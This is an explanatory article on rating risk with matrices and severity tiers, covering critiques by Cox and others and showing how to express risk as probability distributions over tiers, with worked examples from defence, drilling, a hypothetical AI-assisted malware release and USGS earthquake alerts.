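# Reporting risk as probabilities over severity tiers

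## Risk matrices, severity tiers and uncertainty

A risk rating indicates how much attention a possible harm deserves. Engineers, hospitals, armed forces and governments use these ratings to decide which dangers to reduce first and who has to approve the ones that remain. A rating usually combines judgements of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Assessors express how bad it would be by picking a severity tier, which is one of a few ordered categories of harm, such as negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

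Most events can end in more than one way, which makes it hard to assign them a single severity tier. A storeroom fire may scorch a shelf or kill several people, so an assessor who must pick one tier has to decide which outcome to rate. The alternative is to state the probability of each tier. The same choice arises for harms from AI, where the possible outcomes range from trivial to catastrophic and there are few past cases to count.

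### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a table in which assessors rate a risk by its likelihood category and its severity category. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page on military safety, describes matrices that typically have three to eight bands on each axis. Some bands are defined by words alone ("remote", "frequent"), others by a description such as "a single death" or by numbers. Each cell has a priority indicator, which may be a letter, a score or a descriptor such as "high", and many organisations also colour the cells green, amber or red. The ministry notes that the entries are strictly accidents, not hazards, because a hazard, such as stored fuel, has only the potential for harm.

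The worked example in the Ministry of Defence's *Risk Estimation* (2021) has four severity tiers. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths. "Critical" means one death, or several severe injuries or illnesses. "Marginal" means a single severe injury or several minor ones, and "negligible" means at most one minor injury. The example also has six frequency bands, from "frequent" to "incredible". *Safety Risk Management* (2026), the ministry's code of practice for munitions and explosives, gives example numbers for the same six names. The table shows those numbers beside the classes from the 2021 procedure.

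| Frequency band | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | more than 1 in 1,000 | A | A | A | B |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A | A | B | C |
| Occasional | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A | B | C | C |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | B | C | C | D |
| Improbable | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | C | C | D | D |
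| Incredible | less than 1 in 10 million | C | D | D | D |

For storage and transport, the ranges can refer to one person and one system over a year; for launch, they refer to a single firing. Suppose engineers expect a storage accident at a rate of 3 in a million a year, which falls in the "remote" band. The accident is class C if it would kill one person and class B if it would kill two.

The difference matters because staff act on the class. A project may carry a class A risk only for exceptional reasons, and a senior person at two-star level must agree if the operators take it on. A class B risk is undesirable, and a project should accept it only when reducing it is impracticable. The project's safety committee must endorse a class C risk, while class D risks go through normal project reviews. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a tolerable risk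 becomes acceptable only once the project has shown that it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Other organisations set the boundaries between risk classes differently. A briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes the matrix in the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which has the same four tier names and rates each cell High, Serious, Medium or Low. A frequent accident with marginal consequences falls in the top class of the British matrix but the second-highest class of the American one. Setting the boundaries means deciding what risks to tolerate, and in Britain each project's safety committee should agree them. The Ministry of Defence says the classes can help staff to rank risks but are "not a measure of risk".

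### Ordinal tiers and logarithmic scales

Severity tiers form an ordinal scale, so their order has meaning but the distances between them need not. Similarly, the runner in second place in a marathon may have finished one second or ten minutes behind the winner. In the British definitions, "catastrophic" begins at two deaths and has no upper limit, so an explosion that kills two people and one that kills two hundred share a tier. Numbering the tiers preserves their order but does not measure the distances between them. The American standard numbers them from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, while the International Maritime Organization numbers them from 1 for minor to 4 for catastrophic.

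The distance between bands on a scale becomes meaningful once its designers tie each band to a quantity. They usually choose a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The risks on one chart may differ in likelihood by a factor of thousands, and steps of a fixed amount would crowd the rare ones into a single band. According to the Ministry of Defence, adjacent bands on a matrix with numerical axes typically differ by a factor of ten.

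This has a consequence for what a single cell can hold. Take a cell for accidents that happen between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 times a year and kill between 1 and 10 people. Risk, in the sense of expected deaths per year, is the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths:

- lowest corner of the cell: 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001 deaths a year
- highest corner of the cell: 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 deaths a year

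An accident at the highest corner carries 100 times the risk of one at the lowest, but both get the same rating. The ministry itself concludes that the matrix is a coarse tool, good for showing large differences in risk but unsuited to checking whether a system meets a numerical limit.

Logarithmic axes are also why the classes in such a table tend to run in diagonal stripes. A step up in severity multiplies the risk by ten, a step down in frequency divides it by ten, and the two cancel. The maritime matrix, which the ministry reproduces, adds the index numbers for frequency and severity, since log(frequency × severity) = log(frequency) + log(severity). A remote accident (3) with catastrophic results (4) scores 7, and a frequent accident (7) with minor results (1) scores 8. The sum tracks risk only if every step on both axes represents the same factor.

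The factor need not be ten. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, uses likelihood bands that grow roughly fivefold: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. These are probabilities over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two for malicious acts. The five impact tiers are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that this scale is for acute risks, meaning sudden events such as floods and attacks. The government assesses slower pressures, such as climate change and the evolving impact of AI, by a separate method.

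Not every scale is logarithmic. The University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* has four equal bands: up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and more than 75%. Four of the British register's five bands would fit inside the lowest of these, "negligible". The British government puts the likelihood of a future pandemic at 5–25% and labels it "high"; the university would label the same likelihood over the same period "negligible". Readers therefore need to know the scale to interpret a rating.

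### Whether, how bad and how well anyone knows

Someone who takes a bus to work may be unsure whether it will be late tomorrow, whether a delay would last two minutes or an hour, and how good her estimates of both are. These are separate uncertainties, since she could be sure about any one of them and unsure about the others.

Suppose a commuter has taken the same bus for two years, and it has been late about one morning in five. She knows the odds but still cannot say whether it will be late tomorrow, because outcomes vary by chance from day to day. A visitor who arrived last night faces the same chance variation, but he also has epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, because he does not know the odds. If asked for a probability, he too might say one in five. After four late buses in a row, however, he should revise his figure a great deal and the commuter should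 revise hers only a little. Observing more mornings reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it does not make tomorrow's bus more predictable to someone who already knows the odds.

Risk assessors are uncertain whether an accident will happen, how bad it would be, and how well they know either. Each cell in a risk matrix pairs one likelihood with one severity tier, so assessors need a rule for reducing a range of outcomes to a single entry. The Ministry of Defence's munitions code prescribes the worst credible outcome, which is the most severe one that assessors consider realistic. The national register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes.

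The rules sound alike, but the likelihood that accompanies the tier can refer to different things. In the register, it is the chance that the worst-case scenario itself occurs. The UK government rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic with a likelihood of 5–25%, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill, and adds that the real share could be higher or lower. The 5–25% is therefore not the chance of a pandemic of any size. It merges the chance that a new disease spreads with the chance that it spreads that far:

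P(event and tier) = P(event) × P(tier, given the event)

In an invented example, a 20% chance of a pandemic and a 25% chance that it reaches the catastrophic tier give a 5% chance of a catastrophic pandemic. A 10% chance of a pandemic and a 50% chance that it reaches that tier also give 5%. The published likelihood would be the same in both cases, but a planner might well prepare differently for them, since pandemics are twice as likely in the first case and milder on the whole.

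The munitions code has assessors estimate how often an accident will happen and, separately, how severe its worst credible outcome would be. Unless they define each accident so narrowly that it has only one possible outcome, the rating combines the frequency of all such accidents with the severity of the worst, and so overstates how often the worst outcome occurs.

Epistemic uncertainty also affects the severity tier through worst-case assumptions. The munitions code tells assessors to make these assumptions where information is missing or inadequate. A well-understood accident that engineers expect to kill several people can then share a tier with a poorly understood one that might kill as many. The Ministry of Defence's 2021 procedure tells assessors to avoid unrealistic worst-case assumptions because undue pessimism misdirects resources, though it also calls for precaution where uncertainty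 is significant. The finished cell does not show which approach the assessor took.

The Ministry of Defence mentions error bars, in place of a single point, as one way to show this uncertainty. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition of the national register, also gives each impact and likelihood score a confidence rating. The rating takes account of the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that might change the result, and lines extending from the plotted dot represent the uncertainty. These lines show how well the assessors know their scores, but not how widely the outcomes vary. A thoroughly studied type of fire could have short lines and still end in anything from smoke damage to several deaths.

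### One tier or a probability for each

A risk rating can name one severity tier or give a probability for each, and there are serious arguments for naming one. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the government's emergency planning unit, asks departments for one "challenging yet plausible" scenario per risk. Applying the same rule to every risk keeps officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another. It also gives planners something definite to prepare for, such as a number of patients or weeks without power.

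Someone has to choose which pairing of likelihood and consequence to enter for each risk. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is hard when an event such as a fire can end in anything from no harm to multiple deaths, a point that critics of matrices make much more forcefully. The Cabinet Office makes some allowance for this by including additional scenarios in its register where versions of a risk would differ substantially in impact or need different planning.

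A distribution over tiers carries the idea further. It is a set of probabilities, one for each tier, that sum to 100%. Analysts can ask experts for these figures or derive them from a bowtie diagram, which traces the paths from the causes of an event to its outcomes. For the storeroom fire, once it has started, an invented distribution takes up one line:

Negligible 55%, minor 25%, substantial 12%, severe 6%, catastrophic 2%.

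An assessor who must report the worst credible outcome would rate the same fire "catastrophic", or "severe" if she thought a 2% chance of catastrophe too small to be credible.

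## What a single severity level leaves out

### One event, several ratings

Suppose someone uses an AI model to write malicious software and releases it on the internet. The software might infect a few office computers before anyone removes it, or it might spread until banks and power companies in several countries have to shut down. The table gives invented probabilities for each tier of harm, assuming the release has happened, and a representative loss for each tier. It has no row for negligible harm, which has a probability of zero in this example.

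| Tier | Probability | Representative loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 70% | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Substantial | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Severe | 9% | $1 billion | $90 million |
| Catastrophic | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

The last column adds up to a mean loss of about $10.1 billion per release, but no single release in the example costs close to that. On average, 99 in every 100 cost $1 billion or less, and the remaining one costs $1 trillion. The catastrophic tier accounts for about 99% of the mean. Halving its probability would roughly halve the mean, while removing the minor losses would lower it by less than a thousandth of 1%.

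The tier an assessor names for this event depends on which outcome she rates. If she rates the most likely outcome, the release is minor. If she rates the worst credible outcome, it is catastrophic, or severe if she dismisses a 1% chance as too small. Rating a reasonable worst case raises much the same problem, because she has to decide where "highly unlikely extremes" begin. Britain's national register has a likelihood band for scenarios below 0.2%, so 1% is not obviously too small to count.

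She also has to enter a likelihood. Suppose the chance of such a release over the next few years is 30%. She could then pair tier and likelihood in any of these ways:

- the most likely outcome with its own likelihood: minor, 30% × 70% = 21%
- the worst outcome with its own likelihood: catastrophic, 30% × 1% = 0.3%
- the worst outcome with the likelihood of any release at all: catastrophic, 30%

The Ministry of Defence's munitions code can lead to the last pairing, which overstates the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 100.

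British government guides prescribe the two worst-case rules, but rating the most likely outcome looks more like a habit. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes experts who place a risk on the matrix by estimating "the likely outcome" and its probability.

The rules can also be hard to tell apart. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, a practitioner's defence of the method, Talbot (2017) advises assessors to rate the worst credible scenario. For a fall at work, he writes that death is possible but not particularly credible, and that "the most credible outcome" is bruises, a graze or a sprain. This is close to rating the most likely outcome. He also suggests splitting the risk of slipping on a wet floor into separate entries for a minor injury, a major injury and a death, which is close to a distribution over tiers. However, an assessor who fills in the entries one at a time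 has no check that their likelihoods are consistent, and someone reading a long list may not notice that the entries describe the same wet floor.

### Cox's objections to the matrix

In the best-known critique of the method, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued, among other things, that assessors cannot categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

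Suppose a second event is certain to cost $1 billion if it happens, and so is clearly severe. It is two tiers worse than the software release if both are rated by their most likely outcome, but one tier better if both are rated by their worst credible outcome. Two assessors could therefore agree on every probability and loss and still disagree about which event is more severe, so more data would not settle the matter.

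They may also have good reasons to disagree about which event is worse. An insurer that pays at most $500 million per event would expect to pay about $52 million for the release and the full $500 million for the other event. A government that bears the whole loss would expect the release to cost ten times as much as the other event.

Wall makes a similar argument with a simulation of what earthquakes might cost over 20 years. His imaginary decision-maker treats costs above a reference point as losses and costs below it as gains, and weights losses five times as heavily as gains. She concludes from the same simulated costs that the risk is significant if the reference point is 20, but not if it is above about 27.8. Wall argues that a rating depends on preferences as well as on probabilities and outcomes, and that the people who score and colour a matrix are often not the people whose preferences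 should count.

Cox's next objection is that risk matrices have poor resolution. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post about the paper on the blog Eight to Late, explains where the ambiguity comes from. If two hazards have the same colour, the reader can only guess which risk is greater. If one is yellow and the other is red or green, the colours may rank them in the wrong order. The colours reliably rank two hazards only when one is red and the other is green, and only if the matrix's designers coloured the cells consistently.

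Cox's consistency rules allow only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with three colours. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red, and the other three cells are yellow. If hazards were spread evenly over the nine cells, a random pair would have about a 12% chance (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) of containing one red and one green.

Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. If risk is frequency multiplied by severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, since a more severe hazard must be rarer to carry the same risk. The cells have vertical and horizontal edges, so the curve passes through cells with different ratings. Near each point where the rating changes, a slightly smaller risk can get the higher rating.

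Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses an earlier version of the American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. A one-ounce leak is negligible, which gives a rating of medium, while a ten-pound leak is marginal or even critical, which gives a rating of high. Yet the totals run the other way:

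- small leaks: 1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week
- large leak: 10 pounds a week

The machine with the lower rating spills more than five times as much fuel. Calling this an error assumes that harm is proportional to the total weight of fuel spilled, whether it leaks gradually or all at once. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but ten pounds at once would reach a stream, the order in the matrix may be right. The example also assumes that staff rate each leak separately. If they rated a week's leakage as one event, the reversal would disappear.

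### When a coin toss would do better

Cox's most striking claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards are the rarer ones. His demonstration uses a two-by-two matrix and hazards for which

frequency = z − severity

where z is a constant. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and let z be 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35. Both values are low, so its rating is low, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. Its severity is high, so its rating is medium, but its risk is only 0.035.

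This pair is typical of the whole line. Every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below that. A manager who always dealt with medium hazards before low ones would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. This result depends on the hazards lying along this particular line, and a different pattern of negative correlation could lead to fewer errors.

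Severity and probability are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that organisations have worked to make hazards with serious consequences rarer. To see whether the problem arises with real hazards, they used Canadian data on 12 infections that can contaminate donated blood. The severe infections, such as HIV, were rare and the mild ones were common, with a correlation of −0.81.

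The matrix nevertheless ranked the real infections sensibly. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than any infection rated low. Calculated risks within the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium and had risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real infection rated low, had a risk of 3 on the observed figures and 10 on the fitted curve.

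The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. They assigned the severity values themselves, in powers of ten, so the study is better evidence that a reversal can occur than of how often reversals occur.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Drilling engineers use risk matrices heavily, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*. They searched a petroleum-engineering database and found 527 papers. They kept those published in 2000 or later that both recommended the matrix as best practice and demonstrated one. After they discarded repeated examples, 30 papers remained.

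Their main worked example comes from an article that presented it as a typical industry assessment. Drilling fluid escapes from a section of a well, and the engineers consider three bad outcomes. Each outcome has a score from 1 to 6 for probability and another for cost, and a common practice is to multiply the two scores. The table lists the scores beside the expected losses.

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
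|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

Engineers who ranked these risks by score would deal with the fluid loss first and the blowout last, but ranking by expected loss reverses the order. Each loss is the midpoint of a cost range, and since the top range has no upper limit, Thomas and colleagues assumed that it ran from $20 million to $80 million. The fluid loss and the well-control problem have nearly equal expected losses, so their order could easily flip. The blowout's rank is much more secure, because it has the largest expected loss as long as it costs more than $25 million, and the top range starts at $20 million.

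Like the software release, this is one event with several possible outcomes. The same scoring scheme gives the release's minor outcome 6 × 1 = 6, its substantial outcome 4 × 5 = 20, its severe outcome 3 × 6 = 18 and its catastrophic outcome 1 × 6 = 6. The catastrophic outcome ties with the minor one for the lowest score, although it contributes about 140,000 times as much to the mean loss. The comparison is a little unfair because the scale was designed for drilling costs. But even if its designers extended it to give a $1 trillion loss a severity score of 10, the catastrophic outcome would score 1 × 10 = 10, half as much as the substantial one.

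Reversing the numbering can also change how the risks rank. Five of the 30 papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst categories, as the American military standard does for severity. When Thomas and colleagues renumbered the drilling example this way and multiplied again, the blowout moved from last place to first. They found no mathematical theory that justifies multiplying such scores.

All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's consistency rules. In eight, a rare and very costly outcome could fall in a yellow cell while outcomes with smaller expected losses fell in red ones. Definitions also varied, with "frequent" meaning more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another.

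Another possible flaw is that assessors tend to avoid the ends of a scale, but the evidence for this is more mixed. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of the probability scores fell in the middle of the scale, but only 52% of the consequence scores did. If assessors used all five categories of a five-point scale equally, the middle three would hold 60% of the scores.

These faults turn up in work that engineers present to one another as good practice. The sample cannot show how common they are across the industry, because Thomas and colleagues selected papers that promoted the matrix. They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. But they reviewed the design of the matrices and not what happened to the wells, so they did not show that the companies in their sample had made worse decisions.

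### Matrices for screening and discussion

Matrices remain the most widespread tools in risk management, according to *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft safety. Their defenders mostly accept that the ratings are imprecise and argue that critics expect too much of matrices. Talbot regards a matrix as a way to sort many risks into broad groups so that managers can attend to the urgent ones first. He argues that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and that it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. He recommends other tools, such as cost-benefit analysis, for deciding what to spend on each risk.

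This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about resolution, because someone who only wants to separate large risks from small ones does not need to rank every pair. But Talbot goes too far when he adds that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen hazards. In the drilling example, the expected losses give a clear reason to put the blowout first, although they are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them.

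Talbot's argument that matrices prompt discussion is stronger. To fill one in, staff have to talk about what could go wrong and how ready they are for it, which Vatanpour and colleagues consider a good reason to keep the method. Even Thomas and colleagues allow that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any approach that makes people discuss risks will help. However, Talbot concedes that there is little research on such benefits. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the grid, since a team that had to agree on probabilities for several outcomes would presumably have much the same conversation.

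The defence of matrices as screening tools depends on which outcome a team rates. If the team rates the software release by its most likely outcome, the release enters the list as a minor risk, and managers may never look at it again. Rating it by its worst credible outcome avoids this, but puts it in the same tier as an event that has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A team that rates enough risks this way will have many rated catastrophic and little basis for deciding which to address first.

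### What a distribution changes

A distribution over tiers addresses Cox's point about uncertain consequences. Nobody has to call the release either minor or catastrophic, because the distribution gives the probability of each outcome. The insurer and the government can apply their own preferences to the same figures, and a reader can tell the facts from the preferences.

The probabilities are still matters of judgement. An assessor has to estimate several numbers instead of choosing one tier, and she may have little evidence for the smallest probabilities, which can matter most. In the example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2% adds about $10 billion to the mean loss. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the layout of a matrix may bias their estimates, consciously or not. Experts who know how someone will use their probabilities could do the same.

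A distribution over severity tiers distinguishes the release from the event with a 50% chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't distinguish between outcomes within the same tier. That would require changing the tiers.

A distribution also removes the problem of negative correlation within a single event, because it gives each severity its own likelihood. Reversed rankings between events are harder to rule out, because an analyst usually has to reduce each distribution to one number to rank them, and a poorly chosen number can bring the reversals back. Expected loss avoids the mistake in the drilling example, but it requires a monetary value for every tier, which the tier names do not provide.

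Analysts can also combine probabilities. The international standards body ISO, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists as a limitation of matrices that users cannot add up risks, so no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. If ten independent releases each had the software release's figures, their mean total loss would be about $101 billion, and the chance that at least one ended in catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

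Cox also objected that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories, and a distribution alone does not solve this problem. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million per release and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. It would reduce the mean loss by about $1 billion, so a government that cared only about the mean should buy it. But someone who understands how the safeguard works and how often it fails has to estimate the 0.9%.

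## Forms of a probability distribution over tiers

The invented figures for the malicious software release (70% minor, 20% substantial, 9% severe and 1% catastrophic) are probabilities given that the release has already happened. They would suit an emergency team deciding how to respond. An official planning a five-year budget also needs to know how often releases happen, and may care most about the worst one in the period. Analysts can state the same judgement in a form suited to either reader, but "1% catastrophic" means something different in each.

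### Four forms of the same judgement

- A conditional severity distribution gives the probability of each tier, given that the event has happened.
- A set of frequencies gives the number of events expected in each tier per year. These are not probabilities, and they can be greater than 1.
- A worst-harm distribution gives the probability that the most severe event in a stated period falls in each tier. It needs an extra entry for the chance that no event happens.
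- An exceedance probability is the chance that harm reaches a given tier or a worse one, either in a single event or at any time in a stated period.

Suppose releases happen at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The table gives all four forms for this example.

| Tier | Given a release | Releases a year | Worst harm in five years | This tier or worse in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
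| No release | – | – | 36.8% | – |
| Minor | 70% | 0.14 | 37.3% | 63.2% |
| Substantial | 20% | 0.04 | 16.4% | 25.9% |
| Severe | 9% | 0.018 | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 0.002 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the severe row, 9% of releases are severe, or about one every 56 years. The worst release in the next five years has an 8.5% chance of being severe and a 9.5% chance of being severe or catastrophic.

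### Converting between the forms

If events happen at a rate r and each has a probability q of falling in a given tier, events in that tier happen at a rate of r × q. With 0.2 releases a year and a 0.09 probability that a release is severe, severe releases happen at a rate of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 a year.

Converting frequencies to probabilities over a period takes more work, because five years may contain several releases or none. It is easiest to start with the chance that no release exceeds a given tier. Releases worse than substantial make up 10% of the total, so the expected number in five years is 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The five years can be divided into n intervals, each so short that it has almost no chance of containing two such releases. Each interval then has a chance of about 0.1/n of containing one. If the intervals are independent, the chance that none contains such a release is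 (1 − 0.1/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−0.1), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. This is 90.5%, so the chance of at least one release worse than substantial is 9.5%.

The same reasoning works for any tier k:

P(worst harm exceeds tier k) = 1 − exp(−rT × the sum of q above k)

In the example rT is 1, so the formula gives:

- any release at all: 1 − exp(−1) = 63.2%
- worse than minor: 1 − exp(−0.3) = 25.9%
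- worse than substantial: 1 − exp(−0.1) = 9.5%
- worse than severe: 1 − exp(−0.01) = 1.0%

Subtracting each line from the one above it gives the worst-harm distribution. For example, the worst release has a 63.2% − 25.9% = 37.3% chance of being minor.

An analyst can also convert a probability back into a yearly frequency. If P is the chance that harm exceeds a tier during the period of T years, the yearly frequency of such events is −ln(1 − P)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. A 25.9% chance over five years corresponds to 0.06 events a year. If the 30% chance of a release in the earlier calculation covered five years, it would correspond to about 0.07 releases a year, roughly a third of the rate used here.

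For rare events, the expected number of events is almost equal to the probability of at least one. The example has 0.01 expected catastrophes in five years and a 0.995% chance of at least one. The two numbers differ more for common events. One expected release in five years means only a 63.2% chance of at least one.

Converting a conditional distribution into any of the other forms for a given period requires knowing how often the conditioning event occurs. Someone who knows only that 1% of releases end in catastrophe cannot tell whether to expect a catastrophe every decade or every million years.

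### Period, condition and count

Changing the period can change which tier looks most likely, even if nobody changes their mind about the rate or the severity of releases.

| Worst harm | One year | Five years | Fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 81.9% | 36.8% | less than 0.1% |
| Minor | 12.3% | 37.3% | 5.0% |
| Substantial | 3.8% | 16.4% | 31.8% |
| Severe | 1.8% | 8.5% | 53.7% |
| Catastrophic | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

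Most releases are minor, but the worst of the ten or so expected in fifty years is more likely than not to be severe. A reader needs to know the period to interpret any of these figures.

Using different periods for different risks can also distort comparisons between them. Britain's national register gives the likelihood of accidents over five years and of attacks over two, so an accident and an attack that each happen at a rate of 0.02 a year would have likelihoods of 9.5% and 3.9%, and would fall in different bands.

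The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, calculates the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years. It does not predict major earthquakes, since a prediction has to specify the time, place and magnitude, which USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* says no scientist can do. According to World Journal's *灣區未來30年大地震機率74.1%*, an article in a Chinese-language newspaper, the agency now puts the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area at 74.1% over 30 years. This is an exceedance probability with a stated area, threshold and period.

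USGS's *M 7.7 Mandalay, Burma (Myanmar) Earthquake*, a summary of the 2025 earthquake, puts the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more at 60% as of 2 April, and of magnitude 6 or more at 9%. It does not make clear whether these figures cover the next week, the next month or longer. If both cover the same period, there is a 51% chance that the largest aftershock in that period is at least magnitude 5 but below 6.

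A tier's probability depends on the condition as much as on the period. In the software example, the catastrophic tier has a probability of 1% given a release and 1.0% over five years, but these match only because the expected number of releases in five years is one. If better policing halved the rate of releases, the five-year probability would fall to 0.5%, while the probability given a release would stay at 1%.

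A statement also has to make clear whether each probability is the chance of at least one event in that tier or the chance that the worst event falls in it. There is a 50.3% chance of at least one minor release in five years, but only a 37.3% chance that the worst release is minor, because some periods with a minor release also have a more harmful one. The chances of at least one release are 18.1% for substantial, 8.6% for severe and 1.0% for catastrophic. Together with the 50.3% for minor and the 36.8% chance of no release, these figures add up to about 115%, so they do not form a distribution, because five-year periods with releases in more than one tier are counted more than once.

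### When events cluster or the rate changes

The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate, and that the conditional probabilities stay the same throughout the period.

A rate that changes predictably is easy to handle, because only the expected number of events matters. If the rate of releases rose in equal steps from 0.1 in the first year to 0.3 in the fifth, the expected number would still be one, and every five-year figure in the example would stay the same. But if releases also became more harmful over time, the analyst would need separate conditional probabilities for each year.

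Earthquakes on a fault are harder to model because the chance of the next one depends on the time since the last. The USGS 30-year estimate for the Bay Area has risen from 72% in 2014 to 74.1%, partly because the new model includes another decade in which stress built up on the faults, World Journal reports. If the rate were constant, a quiet decade would not change the chance for the next 30 years. The constant-rate formula converts 74.1% over 30 years to 4.4% for a single year, but this is at best a rough average when the risk grows with the time since the last earthquake.

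Events may also come in clusters, as aftershocks do. Suppose software releases always came in pairs, perhaps because a second group copied the first, with one pair every ten years on average. The yearly rate would still be 0.2, but the chance of no release in five years would rise from 36.8% to 60.7%. The chance of a catastrophe would barely change if the severities of the two releases were independent, but would fall to about 0.5% if both releases always did the same amount of harm. Clustering affects the common tiers more than the catastrophic one unless the severities are linked.

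### Earthquake alerts

USGS's *PAGER* (2010) describes Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response (PAGER), an automated system that publishes probabilities over bands of deaths and economic losses. Once seismologists know an earthquake's location and magnitude, the software maps the strength of shaking across the region, adjusting for soft ground and for reports from people who felt it. It then uses a population database to count the people at each level of shaking. A model based on past losses in that country or region turns these counts into estimates of deaths and damage, usually within 30 minutes of the earthquake.

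To estimate deaths, the model multiplies the number of people at each level of shaking by the fatality rate for that level and adds up the results (Jaiswal and Wald, 2010, *An empirical model for global earthquake fatality estimation*). In a hypothetical case where 10,000 people experience violent shaking that kills 1 in 100, and a million experience weaker shaking that kills 1 in 10,000, the estimate is 100 deaths in each group, or 200 in total.

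The system also assigns an alert colour, which is yellow for an estimate of at least one death, orange for at least 100 and red for at least 1,000. The corresponding thresholds for economic losses are $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The higher of the two alerts becomes the overall colour.

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela. The first report on the larger one, USGS's *M 7.5, 16 km SW of Morón, Venezuela* (2026), came out 66 minutes later. USGS moved the epicentre in later versions, including *M 7.5, 28 km SE of Yumare, Venezuela* (2026), from the next day, and *M 7.5, 20 km ESE of Yumare, Venezuela* (2026), from two and a half weeks after the earthquake. The reports do not label very small probabilities, so some columns add up to less than 100%.

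| Deaths | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 17% | 5% | – |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 31% | 44% | 43% |
| More than 100,000 | 7% | 24% | 38% |

The chance of more than 10,000 deaths rose from 38% to 68% and then to 81%. Over the same period, the estimated number of people who experienced "severe" or "violent" shaking rose from 187,000 to about 1.4 million. All three reports carried a red alert, which covers 1,000 or more deaths, so an aid agency that looked only at the colour would have missed the change.

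These are conditional severity distributions. The earthquake has already happened, so they don't require an estimate of how often earthquakes strike Venezuela. They cover only losses from structural damage caused by the magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

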